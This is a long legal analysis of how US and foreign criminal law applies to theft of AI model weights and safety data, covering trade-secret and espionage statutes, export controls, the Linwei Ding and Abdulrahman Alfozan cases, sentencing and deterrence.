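The drawback is a lower maximum penalty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) gives it as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, compared with ten years in prison for attempted theft of trade secrets. Federal law also generally allows a participant in a conversation to record it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation.

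The offence also helps protect confidential safety data because prosecutors need not prove that the information has a market value. For example, it is illegal to use a hidden recorder at a meeting where a safety team discusses which attacks still work on its model.

### Three takers who want something for the file

Suppose an engineer, a hacker and an agent of a foreign ministry each take the weights of the same unreleased model, which an American developer plans to sell.

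An engineer with permission to open a file of model weights copies it to a personal drive and starts work at a rival a week later. Her conduct fits the offence of theft of trade secrets well, since the timing suggests that she meant to benefit the rival or herself, and she must have known that her old employer would be harmed. She would probably argue that she kept the file through carelessness and never meant to use it. A message offering the weights to the rival would refute that defence, and a log showing that she opened the file after changing jobs might too. If the rival's managers did not know that she had brought the weights, only she has committed the offence.

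A hacker who breaks into a developer's network and sells the model weights on a criminal forum commits both computer intrusion and theft of trade secrets. The theft offence requires intent to benefit someone "other than the owner", and the hacker's own profit is enough. A prosecutor would probably charge both offences. If the jury doubted that the developer had taken reasonable measures to protect the weights, it would have to acquit him of the theft but could still convict him of the intrusion. If the buyer works for a foreign intelligence service, the hacker is guilty of economic espionage only if he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit.

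The ministry's agent commits economic espionage as soon as he takes the file for the ministry, even if the ministry wants it for its army and will never make money from it. Proving who sent him is harder. The best evidence may be an intercepted message that an intelligence agency is unwilling to reveal. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge approve a summary for use at trial, but if the defendant cannot get a fair trial without the original, the government may have to choose between disclosing it and dropping the charge.

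Prosecutors can also use 18 U.S.C. 951, which makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. The offence carries up to ten years in prison and does not require a trade secret. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes a case in which company insiders allegedly gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter's users. The Justice Department also charged two Chinese nationals with acting as agents of China, in a case it linked to the Ministry of State Security's intelligence network. Prosecutors must show that the foreign government directed or controlled the agent. The offence is also hard to apply to a government hacker working from abroad, who has arguably not acted in the United States.

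The Espionage Act of 1917 carries heavier penalties, but it protects only information relating to the national defence. Courts have tended to read this as information the government itself holds closely. A commercial model's weights would probably not qualify unless the government had taken charge of keeping them secret.

### An activist who publishes the weights

An activist might take the weights and post them for anyone to download because he thinks no company should control such a model. This would do more lasting damage than the other thefts, but federal trade-secret law applies least well to him because he wants no money.

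Section 1832 requires proof that the defendant intended an economic benefit to someone other than the owner. The activist's lawyer would point out that Congress wrote "intending or knowing" about injury to the owner but only "intent" about economic benefit. This suggests that it is not enough for the activist to know that some people who download the weights will make money from them. A prosecutor could answer that the beneficiary can be anyone, and that the activist plainly wanted people to have free use of something they would otherwise have had to buy.

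Much would depend on what the activist had said. If he announced that start-ups everywhere should be able to build on the model, he more or less declared an intent to benefit them. If he wanted to embarrass the developer over its poor security, or to let researchers check the model for dangers, an economic purpose would be hard to show. Appeals courts seem to have had few chances to settle the question, so a prosecutor who charged him under section 1832 would run a real risk of losing.

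Economic espionage might be easier to prove, because it is enough that the defendant knew a foreign government would benefit, and the benefit need not be economic. Anyone who puts a frontier model on the open internet could expect foreign armies and intelligence services to download it, and a prosecutor could argue that the activist knew this. That would be an aggressive use of an offence that Congress aimed at spies, and a jury would have to find that he actually knew a government would benefit, not just that he ignored the risk.

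An activist who broke into the developer's network has committed computer intrusion and faces up to five years in prison. The gap in the law concerns an activist employee who had permission to open the file. *Van Buren* rules out the intrusion charge, and a trade secret charge under section 1832 is doubtful. Wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years, is possible if he lied to get the file, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential information can be property.

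State law fills much of the gap. Villasenor notes that states have their own criminal laws on trade-secret theft, including California and Texas. In California, intent to deprive the owner of control over the secret is enough. The Texas statute covers anyone who knowingly copies or communicates a trade secret without the owner's consent. California also has a computer-crime law that forbids taking data without permission, and in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) the Ninth Circuit read it as covering people who were allowed to use the computer. Most of the leading American developers are in California, so an activist employee who took model weights or safety data from one of them would probably be guilty of a state offence. But the maximum sentence is generally about three years, and a county district attorney may have little experience of such cases.

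In 1994 a federal judge dismissed charges against David LaMacchia, an MIT student whose bulletin board let people copy commercial software for free, because he had made no money and criminal copyright law then required a profit motive. Congress removed that requirement for large-scale copying in 1997. The change would help little with weights, since it is doubtful that copyright protects them. Congress could also remove the economic-benefit requirement from section 1832, but a broader offence would threaten people who leak documents in the public interest. The existing whistleblower immunity covers confidential reports to officials and lawyers, but not publication.

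### Export controls

Export law bans sending certain things to certain places or people without a licence, even if the sender owns them. A developer can break the law by emailing its own weights to the wrong customer. Prosecutors must prove that the export needed a licence, that the defendant had none and that he broke the rules wilfully. They do not have to prove that the weights were a trade secret, that anyone stole them or that the owner was harmed. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Commerce Department, which runs the licensing system, can also impose civil fines without proving intent.

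The United States briefly had an export rule specifically on model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which dealt mainly with AI chips but also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models no more powerful than the best open ones, and it made exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement, but apparently has not issued one that restricts weights.

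Under the general export regulations, closed weights can go to most countries without a licence. An exporter needs one to send them to a country under a broad embargo, such as Iran or North Korea, or to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. An exporter also needs one if it knows that the weights are for certain weapons programmes or for a military intelligence service in one of several countries, including China. The ministry's agent could easily need a licence for one of these reasons. The engineer would not need one if her new employer is an ordinary American firm, and perhaps not even if it is a private Chinese company that is not on the list. The activist would argue that the regulations do not cover him, because they generally exempt technology that is available to the public.

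The January 2025 rule would have made these cases simpler, at least where the weights went abroad, because prosecutors could have relied on the size of the training run and the lack of a licence. But export prosecutions over AI have so far mostly concerned hardware. The Justice Department has charged a Chinese national and two American citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology, apparently chips. Weights can leave the country over the internet, without passing through a port where customs officers could stop them.

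### Starting and running a prosecution

Most cases begin when the developer reports a theft, because only the developer can see from its logs that someone has copied its files. OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September and says it used its AI models to trace the device's origin before referring the matter to the FBI. Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. According to Gioino, the FBI says he and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, so a slower referral might have left prosecutors without a defendant.

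An employer can search its own computers without a warrant. OpenAI's security staff also opened a bag that Alfozan had left in a printer room, and Gioino reports that they found a second recording board in it. But if a company searches at the FBI's request, a court may treat its staff as government agents and apply the constitutional limits on police searches. Companies and investigators therefore need to agree early about how to divide the work.

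The FBI can search a suspect's home or a rival's servers with a judge's warrant, and a grand jury can compel witnesses to testify. A developer suing a rival, as xAI sued OpenAI, has no such powers. To get a warrant, an agent must show probable cause, but can gather the facts before the suspect knows there is a case.

The US attorney, the chief federal prosecutor for the district, decides whether to bring charges. Under the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors should consider any foreign government's involvement, the harm to the owner, the type of secret, the deterrent value of a prosecution and how effective a civil suit would be. The option of a civil suit should not be the only factor, since nearly every victim can sue. The US attorney's office can usually charge theft of trade secrets without outside approval, although the department urges it to consult the department's computer-crime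 specialists. Economic espionage charges require approval from the head of the department's National Security Division.

A case can start, as Alfozan's did, with a complaint in which an agent sets out the evidence under oath. A grand jury normally has to indict within 30 days of an arrest. From then on the developer is a witness. It has a right to be heard on some matters, such as the sentence, but it cannot settle or withdraw the case, or stop prosecutors from accepting a plea bargain it dislikes. It has to keep supplying staff and records until the case ends.

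Developers may hesitate to call the FBI because they fear a trial will reveal the secret. Section 1835 requires the judge to issue any orders needed to keep a trade secret confidential, consistent with the defendant's rights. The judge cannot order disclosure of anything the owner claims is a secret without first letting the owner object under seal, and the prosecution can appeal a disclosure order immediately. Giving the secret to prosecutors does not forfeit its protection.

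Weights are fairly easy to handle under these rules, because an expert can compute a digital fingerprint of the developer's file and of the defendant's copy, and tell the jury that they match without showing anyone the weights. Safety data is harder to handle, because jurors may have to learn something about the attacks on a model to decide whether a list of them had economic value, and the defence is entitled to challenge that evidence.

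Prosecutors can sometimes avoid having to prove that a real trade secret existed by charging an attempt or a conspiracy. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the defendants had allegedly tried to buy the secret method for making the cancer drug Taxol from an undercover FBI agent. They asked to see the documents so that they could dispute whether these contained trade secrets. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused, holding that for these charges the prosecution had to prove only that the defendants believed they were getting a trade secret. A developer could therefore set a trap for a suspected thief by planting a worthless file labelled as the weights of its next model.

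### The 2026 presidential memorandum and the task force

National Herald reports that when the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, it said the prosecution supported a presidential national security memorandum on safeguarding American advances in superintelligence. The report does not name the memorandum. The best candidate is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in the national security agencies, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. On 29 September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead. In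 October, the department may therefore have used the new term to describe the June memorandum, though it could have meant a different document.

Most of NSPM-11 concerns the government's own use of AI. It directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system on which American forces depend without prior approval. To prevent theft, it directs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The White House statement quoted in *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) also mentions partnerships with private firms to protect American AI from global threats. A president cannot create a crime by memorandum, so prosecutors must still prove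 the same elements. The memorandum can change how many agents and prosecutors work on theft cases and how quickly they respond to developers' reports.

In a memorandum of 13 October, Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate the Justice Department's criminal and civil cases involving AI. Prosecutors must tell the task force, if it asks, when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle a case, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. They only have to notify the task force, and the National Security Division, which has a seat on it, keeps the power to approve economic espionage charges. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* adds that prosecutors can skip the notice in an emergency, for instance when evidence might disappear.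 This exception would presumably apply if a suspect were about to leave the country with a copy of the weights.

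## Prosecutions of insiders at AI and chip companies

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who took files about chips and data centres, is the closest American prosecutors have come to trying someone for the theft of a frontier model. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts. In August the judge acquitted him of the seven counts of economic espionage, and in September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison for the seven remaining counts of theft. The outcome matters to any developer that relies on criminal law, because insiders who take secrets from AI companies will often resemble Ding more than a professional spy.

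### What Ding took and how Google found out

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI data centres. According to The Wire China, he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. A Google security employee testified that this method removed details that the company's monitoring software checked for, such as the author's name and the folder.

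Ding began the uploads on 21 May 2022. That month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, which soon offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. The uploads stopped around April 2023, when he left Rongshu. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

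According to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the jury found that the engineer had stolen material that included details of the chips Google designs for AI, its systems built on graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a network card. None of this is model weights. The files could have helped a competitor build the computers to train a model, but it would still have had to pay for the training.

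News reports give very different figures for how much he took, mostly because they count different things. The first indictment alleged more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. By the trial, prosecutors said he had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They claimed trade secrets in only 105 of those documents. These apparently ran to 2,425 pages, which would explain the "more than 2,000 pages" in official statements. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) refers to 105 pages, probably by mistake.

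Google nearly failed to catch Ding. Early in December 2023 its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him. Ding was in China raising money, while an intern swiped his badge in California to make it look as if he was at the office. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Later that month Ding downloaded the files to his own computer, and on 26 December he resigned.

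Two days after that, someone outside Google told the company about a presentation Ding had given to investors in Beijing. Google cut off his access, collected his laptop on 4 January 2024 and went to the FBI the next day. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Agents searched his house on 6 January and took his passport. They also questioned him without reading him his rights. A judge later found that he could not reasonably have felt free to leave, so the jury never heard the interview. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024.

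### The claim that Google was too open

Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had taken notes to help him remember his work, and that the documents were not trade secrets. They argued that Google had made the material available to more than 160,000 people and labelled it incoherently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (Poritz, 2026) reports that they also pointed to public patents on some of the technology. A defence expert testified that it was very implausible that anyone could reproduce Google's system from the 105 documents.

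The jury rejected these arguments in about three hours. Juries do not give reasons, but there are some possible ones in the law. An owner can share a secret with its staff and still have taken reasonable measures to protect it, provided the staff owe the owner a duty of confidence. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* alleged that every Google employee signed an agreement to protect Google's confidential information, and that Google let only staff with related duties open the files in question. A patent ends secrecy only for what it describes, which is usually much less than an engineer needs to build the invention. Someone who steals only part of a design may still have something valuable.

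Ding's own messages probably hurt his case. In August 2022, when he had already uploaded nearly 600 documents, Rongshu's chairman asked him whether Google's internal library was subject to confidentiality requirements. Ding answered that the documents were, but that what an engineer knew after leaving the job was not, which is a fair summary of trade-secret law.

On 29 June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

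A developer's safety reports may circulate much more widely than its weights. If a company lets all its staff read them without labeling them or recording who opened them, a future defendant would have a stronger version of Ding's argument.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

For economic espionage, prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended or knew that a foreign government or a body tied to it would benefit. Before the trial, Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss these counts because no government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused, holding that section 1831 does not require government sponsorship, as Courthouse News reports. He let the case go to a jury even though he said the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

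Prosecutors had evidence that Ding had contacts with Chinese officials and state-owned companies. In the autumn of 2023 he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and reported that the company would invest 10 million yuan if his start-up incubator took part. He also met officials of a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing. His investor slides named a state-owned supercomputer company as a prospective customer. Around early December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

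These contacts came about five months or more after the last upload. Chhabria told prosecutors in May 2026 that it was "too great a leap" to infer from Ding's dealings in November what he had intended the previous spring, according to Courthouse News. At another hearing in June, prosecutors replied that Ding could have formed the plan as early as May 2022. They also relied on his December 2023 download, which he made when he already had his official contacts, and called it part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

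Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give anyone in it the secrets. In the judge's view, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, reports that Chhabria called it a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence.

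Prosecutors could avoid part of this problem in future cases. Section 1831 covers downloading and possessing a secret as well as taking it, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* cited those parts of the section. If prosecutors had told the jury that the December download was a separate offence, the timing would have supported their case. They would still have had to show more than a wish to sell to the state. The ruling is more open to argument on this requirement, since a seller normally expects the customer to benefit from the purchase.

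The point about timing could matter a good deal for weights, because an engineer might copy the file first and look for a buyer later. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the copying would be ordinary theft, and prosecutors would have to base an espionage charge on a later sale to a foreign ministry.

Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal Chhabria's ruling but face a demanding standard, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. If they won, the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial. When Chhabria ruled, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal.

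### A sentence that depends on provable loss

Federal judges start from sentencing guidelines, which they must consider but need not follow. The guidelines assign theft of trade secrets 6 points, called levels, and add more according to the victim's loss. Loss is the greater of the actual loss and the financial harm the offender purposely sought to inflict. The table uses the rules in force when Chhabria sentenced Ding, and assumes an offender with no criminal record and no other adjustments.

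| Provable loss | Offence level | Recommended prison term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 to 6 months |
| $1 million | 20 | 33 to 41 months |
| $10 million | 26 | 63 to 78 months |
| $300 million | 34 | 151 to 188 months |

Each count still carries a statutory maximum of ten years, so a judge could impose the longest terms only by ordering sentences on several counts to run one after another.

Ding's lawyers argued that he belonged in the top row because Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that he intended any. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they also quoted Chhabria's findings that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company started. They asked for three months of home confinement. Prosecutors wanted 70 months, and the probation office, which advises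 the court, recommended no more than six months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

Chhabria used a sentencing range of zero to six months, so he apparently accepted most of the defence's argument about loss. But Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he thought the range too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which Business Today reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500.

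Immigration law may explain the missing day. Ding is a permanent resident, not a citizen, and a theft conviction with a sentence of a year or more can count as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to fight. The restitution is compatible with a finding of no loss because a court can order an offender to repay some of what the victim spent on helping the investigation, and the guidelines exclude such costs from the loss calculation.

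The guidelines let judges instead consider what the secret cost to develop, but the federal appeals court in Chicago limited this option in *United States v. Pu* (2016). Yihao Pu had copied trading software from the investment firm Citadel. The trial judge sentenced him to three years after treating about $12 million in development costs as the loss he intended. The appeals court set the sentence aside because the evidence did not show that Pu meant to cause a loss of that size. An engineer who copied weights could make the same argument about the training costs.

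If a developer catches the thief before anyone uses the weights, there may be no actual loss, and the recommended sentence falls to almost nothing. For a longer sentence, prosecutors then need evidence of what the thief planned. Strong evidence would include a message offering the file to a competitor for $20 million, or a business plan that counted on taking the developer's customers.

Other sentences for stealing technology vary widely.

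- Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took missile-detection technology, got 46 months and a $100,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. He had admitted in his plea agreement to an intended loss of more than $3.5 million.
- Peter Williams, an executive at a defence contractor who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, got more than seven years for thefts that cost his employer a reported $35 million.
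- One of three former Apple employees charged over secrets from its car project got six months, according to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*.
- Anthony Levandowski, who took a document about self-driving cars from Google before he joined Uber, got 18 months in 2020. President Trump pardoned him before he had served any of it.

### Allegations against engineers at Google and OpenAI

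In February 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Both sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi worked for another company that designs phone processors. Prosecutors allege that they took files on processor security and cryptography, sent hundreds of them to an outside messaging service, and moved some to personal devices and to Iran.

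According to the indictment, Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and she then signed a statement that she had not shared the company's confidential information. She allegedly photographed Khosravi's work screen the night before the couple left for Iran that December. The three defendants are charged with conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. The grand jury did not charge economic espionage, even though it alleged a transfer to Iran. Obstruction carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for trade secret theft, and prosecutors can prove it without showing that any file was a trade secret. The law presumes all three innocent.

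Photographing a screen leaves no record of a download, and Ding's copying into a notes app was nearly as hard to detect. Both methods would work well for stealing a list of attacks that get past a model's safeguards, but not for stealing weights, which consist of billions of numbers.

A hidden recorder can also capture confidential information that was never written down. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer arrested over the recorder at OpenAI, planted it around 28 September 2026 in a room where staff often discussed research and product plans. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that, according to the complaint, Alfozan had used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and where the company's leaders met. The complaint also alleges that someone using a chatbot account linked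 to his wife had asked about building a recorder, disguising it and accessing it remotely.

OpenAI told AP it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He first appeared in court on 13 October, and the court set a detention hearing for 19 October. He too is presumed innocent. If the dates in the complaint are right, OpenAI found the recorder about two days after he planted it, whereas Google learned of Ding's plans 19 months after his first upload.

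### The wider record of Economic Espionage Act cases

Prosecutions under the Act are rare. In a study for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, law professor Andrew Kim examined 190 cases against 276 defendants from 1996 to 2020. That is about eight cases a year, compared with 1,500 private suits in 2025. Kim's count may miss sealed cases, but not enough to explain the difference.

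Most cases are for theft rather than economic espionage, and espionage charges have had mixed results at trial. In 2014 Walter Liew, a California engineer, became the first person convicted of economic espionage by a jury. He had sold DuPont's method of making a white pigment, and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors showed that he had contracts worth more than $20 million with companies controlled by the Chinese government. They lacked that kind of proof against Ding. In 2024 another San Francisco judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker, of economic espionage over secrets from the American company Micron. Fujian Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, had already pleaded guilty to theft and agreed to a $60 million fine.

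Critics say that the government charges people of Chinese descent too readily. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), Kim examined a sample of 136 cases with 187 defendants, inferring ethnicity from names. About one in five defendants of Asian descent were never found guilty of espionage or any other serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants. Sentences averaged about 25 months for convicted defendants of Chinese descent and 11 months for those who were not Asian. In a 2021 update, Kim estimated that about one in three Asian defendants may have been falsely accused.

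These figures do not prove bias by themselves. Prosecutors sometimes drop a case against a guilty person, for instance to keep a secret out of court, so Kim's estimates of wrongful accusation are probably too high. The sentencing guidelines also add offense levels when an offender means to send a secret abroad, which would explain some of the longer sentences. But charges against one group failed twice as often, which is harder to explain unless prosecutors brought them on weaker evidence. In 2013, for example, prosecutors accused two former Eli Lilly scientists, Guoqing Cao and Shuyu Li, of passing drug secrets worth $55 million to a Chinese competitor, but dropped the case the following year.

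Much of the criticism concerns the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in 2018. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* found 77 cases under it, of which 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because many were in China, out of reach of US prosecutors. Many of the other defendants were academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or jobs. One was Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher in Tennessee. A judge acquitted him of wire fraud and false statements in September 2021 (Thomas, 2021, *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*). The judge found no evidence that Hu had intended to deceive NASA (Times Higher Education, *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*).

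The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's National Security Division, said he had found no racial bias in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. The department has also defended its focus on China by saying that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. This is weak evidence that the focus was justified, since the figure comes from the department's own charging decisions and would be high even if those decisions were biased.

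The same dispute arose in Ding's case. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding with espionage if another country had been involved, according to Law360. But *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. The theft counts survived, and the evidence for them was strong.

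### Whether prosecutions deter

The number of thefts these prosecutions prevent is hard to measure, because an engineer who decides not to copy a file leaves no trace. The best guide is research on other crimes, which the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. However, most of this research concerns crimes such as burglary and drink-driving, and an engineer planning a new career may weigh the risks more carefully than a burglar does.

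An example with invented numbers shows how the chance of conviction and the length of the sentence interact. An engineer expects to gain $2 million by taking a secret to a start-up. If convicted, he would spend a year in prison and lose freedom, pay and the right to stay in the country, a loss he values at $4 million. Under the deterrence condition, he has reason to hold back only if he thinks the chance of conviction is above one in two. If he faced a six-year sentence and valued the loss at $10 million, a chance above one in five would be enough. This supports the prosecutors' argument that a long sentence would help deter others in Silicon Valley. But Ding got past Google's monitoring for more than a year, and an engineer who had seen that might have put his own chance of conviction below one in five.

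Prosecutions can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. AI companies recruit many engineers from the same community. Some of those engineers may work elsewhere, and others may hesitate to report a colleague if they think the authorities will treat any connection with China as evidence.

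Ding came to fear American law, but it did not stop him. While promoting Zhisuan in China in late 2023, he told a colleague, "I won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now." He later returned for what he meant to be a short trip, and the FBI came to his house the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

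## How other countries define and punish the offence

Linwei Ding was acquitted of economic espionage because of section 1831's requirement of foreign benefit. Several other countries require prosecutors to prove less. Taiwan and South Korea punish people who take certain technologies for use abroad, even if no foreign state is involved. Japan's main offence has no foreign element. None of the laws in the table mentions AI model weights by name.

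| Law | What it protects | Foreign link | Prison term | How it treats model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, National Security Act 2023, section 2 | Trade secrets, broadly defined | Acting for a foreign power, or meaning to benefit one | Up to 14 years | General definition covers them |
| Taiwan, National Security Act | Trade secrets in listed technologies | Acting for a foreign state or a body it controls | 5 to 12 years | Covered only if listed, and apparently not listed |
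| Taiwan, same act | Trade secrets in listed technologies | Meaning to use the secret abroad | 3 to 10 years | Same |
| South Korea, industrial technology law | Listed "national core technologies" | Knowing that someone will use them abroad | 3 years or more | Apparently not listed |
| Japan, Unfair Competition Prevention Act | Trade secrets | None | Up to 10 years | General definition covers them |
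| China, Criminal Law, article 219-1 | Trade secrets | Acting for any foreign organisation or person | Up to 5 years, or 5 to 15 if serious | General definition covers them |
| EU, Trade Secrets Directive | Trade secrets | None | Left to member states | General definition covers them |

### Britain's foreign power condition

In the English case *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student obtained the proof of an exam paper, read it and meant to return it. The court held that this was not theft, because confidential information is not property that can be stolen. Britain still has no general crime of trade-secret theft. An engineer who took model weights to another British company might face charges of fraud or computer misuse, but neither fits that conduct as well as the American offence of trade-secret theft.

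The Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023) lists three new espionage offences in UK law, which cover protected information, trade secrets and assisting a foreign intelligence service. Section 2, *Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets*, applies to anyone who obtains, copies, records, keeps or discloses a trade secret without authority, if the person knows "or ought reasonably to know" that the conduct is unauthorised. The definition of a trade secret is wider than the American one because the owner need not have taken any measures to protect the information, provided that one could reasonably expect such measures. A British case would therefore not fail on this point because of a developer's careless security, as an American case might.

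Prosecutors must also show a link to a foreign power, which the *National Security Act 2023* defines to include a foreign government, its agencies and its governing party. The link exists if the person acts for a foreign power and knows this, or ought reasonably to know it from other facts they know. It can be indirect, through one or more companies. Suppose a consultancy pays an engineer for a copy of model weights, and he never asks who the client is. If a reasonable person who knew the same facts would have realised that a foreign ministry was paying, he is guilty, whereas section 1831 would require actual knowledge or intent. Someone who acts on his own initiative is also guilty in Britain if he intends to benefit a foreign power, and prosecutors need not identify which one.

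Section 2 also covers some thefts that happen entirely abroad, if a British person or company possesses or controls the secret. A foreign hacker who copied a London company's weights from a Norwegian data centre for his government would therefore commit the offence. American trade-secret law might not cover the same theft from an American company.

### Taiwan's list of core technologies

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in May 2022 to protect its high-tech industries from what the Justice Ministry called "hostile foreign forces and their proxies" (AFP, *Taiwan tightens laws against China economic espionage*, 2022). The Act now contains two trade-secret offences, economic espionage and overseas use. Economic espionage means taking a secret for a foreign state, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile force, or for a body that one of them controls. The overseas-use offence requires only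 an intention to use the secret outside Taiwan, so a prosecutor does not have to link the theft to a government.

Courts can fine an offender up to ten times the gain. They can also fine the employer, unless it did its best to prevent the crime. Thieves who turn themselves in may be exempted from punishment, and must be exempted if their surrender leads the authorities to their accomplices or prevents serious harm to national security. That rule could help in a case about model weights, since the thief may be the only person who knows where the copies are.

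Both offences apply only to secrets in "national core key technologies", which the cabinet lists. The offences took effect more than a year after the legislature passed them, when the government published the first 22 items on 5 December 2023 (Taipei Times, 2023). AI models were not among these items, which ranged from ramjet engines to aquaculture and chipmaking at 14 nanometres or below, according to Taiwan News' *【國家安全法】台灣公布22項不得外流關鍵技術 涵蓋14奈米以下製程、後量子密碼技術* (2023).

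In 2024, Taiwan's government proposed adding the design of high-performance AI chips to its list of core national technologies (Taipei Times, 2024). It later expanded the list from 32 to 42 items (Chuang and Chan, *Taiwan expands list of core national technologies to strengthen trade secret protection*). On 11 November 2026 it proposed four more, including substrates for advanced AI chips (聯合新聞網, *國家核心關鍵技術擴至46項 高階AI晶片載板、無人機飛控技術入列*). The proposal would also rename an existing item as AI-based network defence. These entries cover AI hardware and one use of AI, but a trained model itself does not obviously fall under any of them.

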